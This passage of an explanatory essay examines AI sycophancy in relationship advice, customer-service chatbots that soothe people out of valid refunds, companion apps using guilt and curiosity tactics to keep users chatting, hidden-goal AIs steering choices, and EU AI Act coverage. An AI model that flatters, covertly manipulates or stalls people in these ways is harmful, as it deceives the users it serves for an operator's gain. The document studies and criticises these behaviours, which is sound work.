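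The harm, if there was any, came from repetition. A friend who says "that's understandable" once is being kind, but by the tenth time it starts to sound like a judgment about who is right. A second AI model checked every message before the student saw it, but rejected only 2.6% of them because each one looked fine by itself. Anthropic describes the same weakness in its own safeguards, which mostly examine one exchange at a time and may miss patterns that build up over a long conversation.

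In a second study, Bergen and Kraus told the AI to affirm an answer only if it would help in the negotiation, and to push back when that was productive. The AI had to challenge vague answers, ask questions such as "What if your roommate sees this completely differently?", and get students to consider how likely their plan was to work. Bergen and Kraus also made the checking model stricter, and it now rejected 22.2% of messages. Among 22 new students, the share of affirming messages dropped to 16.8%.

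The students' trust in this version rose from 3.00 to 3.41, which was no longer statistically significant. Bergen and Kraus suggest that people used to agreeable chatbots may find a less agreeable one jarring, though a group of 22 is too small to tell. They also give no figures for how important the issues seemed to these students afterwards. So the new instructions made the AI affirm less, but it is unknown whether they made the students more flexible.

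Anthropic tried to change the model itself by training it on made-up relationship conversations. It based these on ways people had got Claude to give in, such as criticising its first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two replies to each conversation, and another copy of Claude graded them against the document that sets out how Claude should behave.

To test the new models, Anthropic used real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button and in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. The new model had to continue each conversation as though the earlier replies were its own, which makes it harder to change course. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved in other areas. In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts were clingy. An older model, Sonnet 4.6, changed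 its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said the texts weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had been describing anxious thoughts throughout.

This is encouraging, but the test used only conversations that had already gone wrong, so it doesn't show that the 25% rate fell to 12.5%. If some of those conversations had gone wrong with Opus 4.6, the test was also harder on that model than on its successor. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training, because much else changes between models. Its own models did the grading, and people checked only a small sample. All these findings are about the models of spring 2026.

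### When the user has good reason to complain

A model that never took sides would score perfectly on these measures of sycophancy, but it would be a terrible adviser to someone whose partner is abusing them.

Suppose a woman writes that her husband keeps her bank card and she has to ask him for petrol money. An AI that has learned to consider the absent person might ask, "Could he be worried about your finances? How do you think this looks from his side?" She replies, "No, you don't understand. He's done this for years. He checks the mileage when I get home." The mileage is a new and worrying fact, even though she is also criticising the AI's first assessment and adding more one-sided detail, as the users in Anthropic's training conversations did. If the AI kept to its first assessment, it would make the same mistake as the counselling models that Lee and colleagues' simulated clients drew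 into gaslighting.

Ella's father also pushed back, but he added only that his ex was always like this. An AI should change its mind when it learns something new, but not when the user is merely annoyed or repeats the point. This distinction is imperfect because people can invent facts that an AI can't check. The husband might be using the same chatbot, and he could write, "My wife hides money and lies about where she's been, and I'm the one who has to keep track." If the AI sympathized and told him he was right to be vigilant, it would help him control her.

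None of the studies of sycophancy above measured how often a model wrongly doubts a person who is being abused, and their measures may hide this error. Cheng and colleagues counted willingness to apologise and make amends as the better outcome. That makes sense for somebody who hung rubbish on a tree, but a woman who apologises to a controlling husband may only be giving him more power over her. Sharma and colleagues counted it as a distortion when Claude firmly confirmed that a spouse was abusive, though they couldn't tell from their method which spouses were. Victims do sometimes play down abuse, so Claude must occasionally have been right to treat a user's second thoughts as minimising.

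A better test would count both kinds of mistake. Researchers could write pairs of stories that open with the same complaint, then reveal facts that support it in one version and undermine it in the other, and check whether the model becomes more sympathetic to the complaint in the first and less in the second. The Reddit forum could also help, since its readers often decide that the writer did nothing wrong. A model that told those writers to apologise would be failing as badly as one that praised those the readers blamed.

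Until such tests exist, an AI can limit the damage by raising safety concerns on weaker evidence than it would need to judge anyone. Sharma and colleagues found people telling Claude about violence at home and other immediate dangers, and argue that their safety should come before concerns that the AI is doing too much of their thinking. Mistakenly suspecting abuse also risks less harm than missing it. If the husband holds the card because they both agreed to it after she ran up debts, suggesting that she call a domestic abuse service wastes some of her time and perhaps offends her. If he is controlling her and the AI encourages her to see his point of view, she may not ask anyone for help again.

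The AI can make that suggestion without calling him an abuser. It could write, "I can't judge your marriage from here. But if you're afraid of what he'd do if you asked for the card back, please talk to a domestic abuse service before you raise it with him." That would be good advice even if his version of events were true.

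## Whose interests does emotional steering serve?

In customer disputes, the AI usually belongs to one side, which can save money by changing how the other side feels. A shop that runs its own chatbot cares a great deal about whether a customer gets a refund, while the company behind a general chatbot has little to gain from which spouse holds a bank card.

### A refund that turns into sympathy

Suppose Dana buys a $600 fridge that never gets cold. The shop's policy promises a full refund to anyone who reports a fault and asks for a refund within 30 days. On day 26, Dana tells the shop's chatbot that the fridge doesn't work, that she has thrown away a week's food, and that she is furious.

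The chatbot says that it is sorry, that losing a week's food is horrible, and that anybody would be upset. It asks how Dana is managing. She had expected a fight, so she softens and explains that a neighbour is keeping her milk. The chatbot thanks her for her patience, gives her a $60 voucher for the stress, and suggests leaving the fridge to settle for a few days. Dana accepts and gives the chat five stars. On day 31 the fridge is still warm, and she has missed the deadline.

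The chatbot never mentioned a refund, though it didn't refuse one either. Anyone reading the record would see a customer who calmed down and left happy, but the shop kept $540 that Dana could have had back.

A better reply would have been shorter, and it would have gotten Dana her refund while still being sympathetic: "I'm sorry, that's a lot of food to lose. You're within 30 days, so you can return the fridge for a full refund. Shall I book the collection?"

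If the shop's managers keep whichever version of the chatbot gets high ratings and issues few refunds, they may end up with one that behaves this way without anyone at the shop having planned it.

### Two questions about influence

To separate manipulation from ordinary kindness, it helps to ask whether the influence would still work if the person knew its aim, and who gains from it.

If Dana had known that the voucher and the wait would make her miss the deadline, she would have asked for the refund. The influence worked because she didn't know, and the shop gained at her expense. By contrast, the married couples who wrote about their quarrels from an outsider's point of view could know what the exercise was for and still benefit.

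*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction. It describes persuasion as open guidance through arguments and ethical appeals, and manipulation as covert influence towards a hidden aim, often by exploiting someone's biases or emotional weak spots.

Neither question is enough alone. A threat such as "drop the complaint or we'll close your account" works even on someone who knows its aim, so the second question is needed to identify it as coercion. Conversely, a support agent might chat about the weather until a furious caller calms down, then pay the full refund. The tactic might fail if the agent announced it, but the caller loses nothing.

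The second question also needs care, because both sides often gain. A shop that pays refunds promptly, for example, may keep its customers. The answer depends on whether the person ends up with less than they would have accepted had they understood what was going on.

### How each approach can go wrong

Dana's chatbot shows how calming a customer can lead them to stop pressing a valid claim. Soothing an angry customer is fine if the claim moves forward at the same time. The risk is delay, which usually hurts the customer more than the company. If a company's AI suggests a pause, it should state the deadline and preferably extend it.

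Reflecting can do harm in a less obvious way. Suppose the chatbot says, "It sounds as though the worst part is having no fridge with small children at home. Is that right?" Dana says yes, she can't go another week like this. A mediator could use that answer to find terms that suit both sides, but the shop's agent now knows how desperate she is and can offer a cheap repair tomorrow or a refund in three weeks. If Dana knew that her answer would shape the offer, she probably wouldn't give it. The chatbot could avoid the problem by telling her about the refund before asking how she feels.

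A neutral tone can hide the company's framing. The chatbot might say nothing about Dana's feelings and write, "You have two options: a repair within 14 days or a $60 voucher." This looks like plain information, and a customer who would distrust gushing sympathy may not think to ask what is missing. So even an AI that stays out of people's feelings has to list the options that cost its employer money.

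A shop has little reason to make Dana angrier, but an app that earns money from her attention might. Questions like "They did *what*? What else have they put you through?" seem to surface her complaint, but if they never lead to a claim, she may spend an hour getting angrier and still have no refund. She would probably close the app if she knew the questions were there to keep her typing.

### Happier customers with the same problem

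Companies already use AI to help their support staff, and the results show how much customers' feelings can differ from the outcomes they get. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support agents as their company gradually introduced an assistant that suggested replies. The developers had designed it to favour empathetic replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Their customers' messages became more positive, by about half a standard deviation, and requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter, from around 6% of chats.

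Customers might ask for a manager less often because agents are solving their problems, or because pleasant replies discourage them from pressing claims a manager would have granted. The first explanation seems more likely here, because most customers wanted help with things like payroll or getting into an account, which the company had no reason to refuse. A drop in requests would be harder to interpret if customers wanted their money back.

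A newer experiment does cover refunds, along with returns, exchanges and similar problems. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked with the online retailer Alibaba, which randomly gave about half of 5,940 fairly new support agents an AI assistant for four weeks in early 2024. The assistant suggested what was wrong and what to do about it, and agents could send, edit or ignore the suggestion.

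Using the suggestions raised customers' ratings by an estimated 0.18 points on a five-point scale and cut the share of one- and two-star ratings from 35% to about 30%. But customers were no less likely to come back about the same problem within three days, which happened after 38% of chats, so there was no sign that the company had solved more of their problems.

This doesn't mean that Alibaba was brushing customers off. The assistant offered diagnoses and solutions rather than sympathy, and the chats were a little quicker, which is a benefit. Customers also rated only about 15% of chats. But customers whose agents had the assistant wrote shorter messages, sent more brief replies of agreement and uploaded fewer pictures. A picture of a broken product is often the best evidence a customer has, so an AI that speeds up a chat could give some customers less chance to make their case.

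A company that looks only at ratings would count Dana's chat as a success. To find out whether it was, the company would have to check whether she came back and whether it paid what its policy promised.

Angry customers may be harder to charm than other people. In *Blame the Bot* (2022), Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues asked people to imagine buying a camera that arrived broken just before a trip. Some read a version with extra delays and unhelpful phone calls, to make them angrier. Everyone then dealt with either "Jamie", a chatbot with a face that called itself "I", or an "Automated Customer Service Center" that handled the complaint the same way. Both ended by promising someone would be in touch.

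The angry customers gave Jamie 2.09 stars out of five and the automated centre 2.58. Among customers who weren't angry, the difference wasn't significant. A further experiment, with a different camera problem, suggested why angry customers rated Jamie lower. People expected more of Jamie than of the automated centre, but afterwards thought it had done no more for them. Crolic and colleagues argue that angry people are more willing to punish a company for disappointing them.

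In another of their experiments, everyone was angry, and the humanlike chatbot again hurt people's opinion of the company when it left their problem unresolved. When it answered their question and confirmed that the camera would arrive in time, being humanlike did not significantly hurt their opinion. This suggests that seeming friendly does little to make up for failing to solve the problem. But these chatbots relied largely on drop-down menus, so their limits were obvious within minutes. A current LLM can convincingly appear concerned for much longer, so Dana might not feel let down until day 31.

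### Protecting the person who answers

Support staff have interests too, and the person who takes Dana's call isn't to blame for her broken fridge. Crolic and colleagues cite an estimate that as many as one in five call-centre interactions involve hostile, angry customers. Workers who regularly face that hostility have a good claim to some protection from it.

In Japan, customer harassment is common enough to have its own abbreviation, *kasuhara*, and employers have had a duty to protect staff from it since October 2026. The Japanese telecoms company SoftBank sells call centres a tool called SoftVoice, which makes an angry caller sound calmer to the operator in real time without changing the words (SoftBank, 2026). The idea came from an employee scheme for new businesses (SoftBank, 2024).

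In SoftBank's tests, the altered voices scored more than 30% lower on an index of perceived anger, and the tool had no measurable effect on call quality or on how long operators took. Asia News Network's *Japan’s SoftBank launches AI service for call centres* reports that trials cut employees' mental burden by over 30%. A lower mental burden would be a more important result, because a voice can sound less angry without the operator feeling any better, but SoftBank's own account of the launch gives the figure only for perceived anger.

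Operators can know that SoftVoice is softening the caller's voice and still find the call easier, just as ear defenders work on people who know they are wearing them. SoftVoice is less worrying than a filter that rewrites messages, because it helps the operator while leaving the complaint in the caller's own words.

The caller could still lose something, because tone of voice carries information. If Dana keeps insulin in the fridge and is close to panic, she may sound only annoyed by the time her voice reaches the operator. She might mention the insulin, but frightened people don't always explain themselves well. A light on the operator's screen could show that the original voice was much more agitated, and the operator could choose whether to hear it.

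SoftVoice can also play automated warnings to callers who use abusive language or stay on the line too long. A warning about abuse is reasonable if the system recognises abuse correctly. A warning about length is harder to defend, because the call may be long only because the company keeps failing to solve the problem. A SoftBank official told Asia News Network that it is often difficult to define customer harassment clearly, and a company that profits when people hang up shouldn't be the only one to decide what counts as harassment.

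### Chatbots that steer people

Nothing described so far requires anyone to build a chatbot to manipulate people. Researchers have also studied what happens when a chatbot tries to steer people, whether or not its makers intended it to.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o hold short conversations on six popular apps that offer an artificial friend or partner, then say goodbye, 200 times on each. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies tried to stop the user leaving, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting at a secret. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which was designed for mental wellness, never gave such replies, so a chatbot can be friendly without them.

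The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 people chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion either wished them a peaceful day or used one of five tactics from the apps. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
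| "I exist solely for you" and a plea to stay | 42 | 0.9 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 |
| A complaint that the user hadn't answered | 55 | 1.5 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 |

All five tactics kept people longer than a friendly goodbye did, and enjoyment didn't explain the difference. The promise of one more thing kept people by making them curious. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after every tactic, but not why they stayed longer, which fits the short, corrective replies some people sent, such as "Are you threatening me?" De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations that people continued, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave.

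The extra time was under two minutes, and the participants were paid volunteers who had only just met the companion. In another experiment, the tactics also made people more inclined to stop using the app and to complain about it. Even so, making people angry can lead them to send a chatbot more messages, which gives a company paid per message or per advertisement a reason not to calm them down.

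These results also complicate the question about knowing the aim. A companion chatbot that begs someone not to leave makes that aim obvious, yet the plea still works a little. It hides that nobody is suffering and that the company earns more from longer chats. For the question to be a meaningful test, the person has to know the operator's aim as well as the chatbot's stated one.

Sabour and colleagues tested hidden aims more directly. They gave 233 participants imaginary problems, some about money and others about emotional matters such as conflict. For the emotional problems, participants rated one sensible response and three harmful ones, which were withdrawing, venting and blaming themselves. Participants then discussed the choice with an AI and rated the options again. One AI tried to help. Another had secret instructions to push a harmful option, and a third had the same instructions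 plus a list of psychological tactics.

When discussing emotional problems, people moved towards a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the helpful AI, 42.3% with the secretly instructed one and 41.5% with the one that also had a list of tactics. The list made no noticeable difference, so a company could steer people by giving its AI a hidden goal, without needing an expert in manipulation. Most people didn't notice the hidden goal, and 86% of those who discussed emotional problems found the secretly instructed AI helpful, compared with 87% for the honest one.

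The AI given the tactics mostly relied on being pleasant, using pleasure in about 46% of its replies to emotional problems and guilt trips in only 5%. An angry customer might be prepared for a rude chatbot, but Dana's was pleasant to her. Still, the problems were imaginary, so people lost nothing by accepting bad advice about them. The researchers also decided in advance which options were harmful, though a real person may sometimes have good reason to withdraw from a conflict.

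Customers and sellers can also use AI to steer each other. A seller might ask a chatbot to write a message that makes a buyer feel too guilty about a struggling family business to want a refund. *Agentic Relationship Harm* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) measured how readily an AI would help with such manipulation. The researchers wrote 110 requests, half in the voice of people trying to manipulate someone and half in the voice of people who feared that someone was manipulating them.

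A small open model, Llama 3.2, gave harmful help with 69% of the manipulative requests, according to an AI judge. A general instruction to behave safely reduced this only to 60%. A filter designed to catch manipulation in relationships cut it to zero without affecting the help given to possible victims.

The zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because the filter blocked replies that a judge had marked as harmful, and the same judge then scored the rest. The filter was also given advance information about which requests came from manipulators. However, a second AI judge found no harmful help in the filtered replies either, and without the advance information the filter wrongly blocked only one reply to a possible victim. The second judge put the unfiltered model's rate of harmful help at 36%, lower than the first judge did, so the measured size of the problem depends heavily on the judge.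 Larger commercial models, which usually get more safety training, may refuse more often.

Some requests are hard to judge from their wording. "Help me make an urgent money request feel emotionally reasonable" could come from a scammer, or from a plumber whose customer hasn't paid for three months. An AI could ask what the money is for, then help the plumber explain the unpaid bill and its consequences, but it shouldn't help either of them make up a hardship, such as a sick child.

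### What the EU's AI Act covers

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI that uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. But the ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to decide something they otherwise wouldn't have, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The effect doesn't have to be intended.

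If Dana lived in Europe, her case might meet the first two conditions, since the chatbot left out the fact she most needed. Harm would be harder to establish, because a regulator may not consider a $540 loss significant. A lawyer could argue that thousands of such losses add up, because the Act also mentions harm to groups, but the shop would surely dispute this. A company that breaks one of the Act's bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the same maximum for the newest bans.

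Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* summarises the July 2026 amendments that introduced those new bans. The bans concern sexual images of people who haven't consented and child sexual abuse material, not disputes. The amendments left the ban on manipulation in place.

The Act separately bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. But as Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains, the Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that works from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour. According to the law firm Freshfields, the European Commission's guidelines also limit the ban to systems that use biometric data, and count anger among the emotions it covers.

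Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025) points out that voices, faces and the way somebody types are biometric data, but what they write is not. The Act therefore bans an employer from using AI to infer that a worker is angry from the rhythm of her typing, but doesn't ban inferring it from her words. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) gives the example of software that works out the emotional tone of a text, which the draft guidelines also put outside the ban.

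So a chatbot that decides from Dana's messages that she is furious and adjusts its offer is not using emotion recognition as the Act defines it, but a phone system that infers her anger from her voice is. Even on the phone, the workplace ban wouldn't help her, because she is a customer. The company would have to tell her that it was using emotion recognition, but most of the stricter duties for such high-risk systems don't apply yet. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* lists 2 December 2027 as their new start date.

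This line makes some sense, because people can choose their words more easily than they can control their voices, so a system that listens to the voice is more intrusive. But a large share of customer disputes now happen in writing, and the jersey experiments suggest that an LLM can estimate someone's anger fairly well from a message. The rules on emotion recognition therefore don't cover the systems that matter most in these disputes.

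Older consumer law may protect Dana better. EU rules already forbid traders from misleading customers by omitting important information, and a buyer's legal rights over faulty goods last much longer than 30 days. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) also reports on a plan to ban ten specific manipulative design practices. Such a list could be easier to enforce than a general ban that requires proof of significant harm, provided it covers what chatbots say as well as how buttons look.

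### What disclosure can and cannot fix

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. Piñeiro (2026) reports in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia* that the Commission published guidelines on this and the Act's other transparency duties in July. Friedman (2026) writes in *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling* that the sparkle symbol many apps use to mark AI features isn't enough.

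A label like this stops a company from passing off its chatbot as a sympathetic employee, but it does little to prevent emotional steering. The people who stayed to reassure a companion chatbot that acted needy knew it was an AI. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, an AI label did not weaken the effect of flattery.

A disclosure can help the company more than the customer. Crolic and colleagues had a humanlike chatbot warn angry people that it was "just a bot" and that they shouldn't get their hopes too high. People then expected less, and the chatbot no longer hurt their opinion of the company, but the warning did nothing to solve their problem. A shop could easily use the same warning to lower a customer's expectations of getting a refund.

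Dana needs to know whom the chatbot works for and what her options are. The chatbot might begin, "I'm the shop's assistant. I can arrange a repair, a voucher or a full refund, and you have until Friday to ask for the refund." If she then chooses the voucher, she knows she could have had a full refund instead.

Suspicion alone may not protect people. In Sabour and colleagues' money problems, 29% of the people who talked to the AI equipped with psychological tactics mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked. Yet that AI moved people towards harmful choices in about 60% of cases. The figures don't show whether those who noticed resisted better, but if they did, it wasn't enough to protect the group as a whole.

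Disclosure also can't help someone who has nowhere else to go. If the chatbot is the only way to reach the shop, Dana may understand that it is stalling and still have a fridge that doesn't cool. She needs a person or an outside body that can overrule the chatbot.

Also, not every tired, angry customer will read a notice and work out what it implies, so a consumer group could test the chatbot for them. It could submit a hundred claims that the shop's policy covers, half polite and half furious, and compare how many of each the shop refunds.
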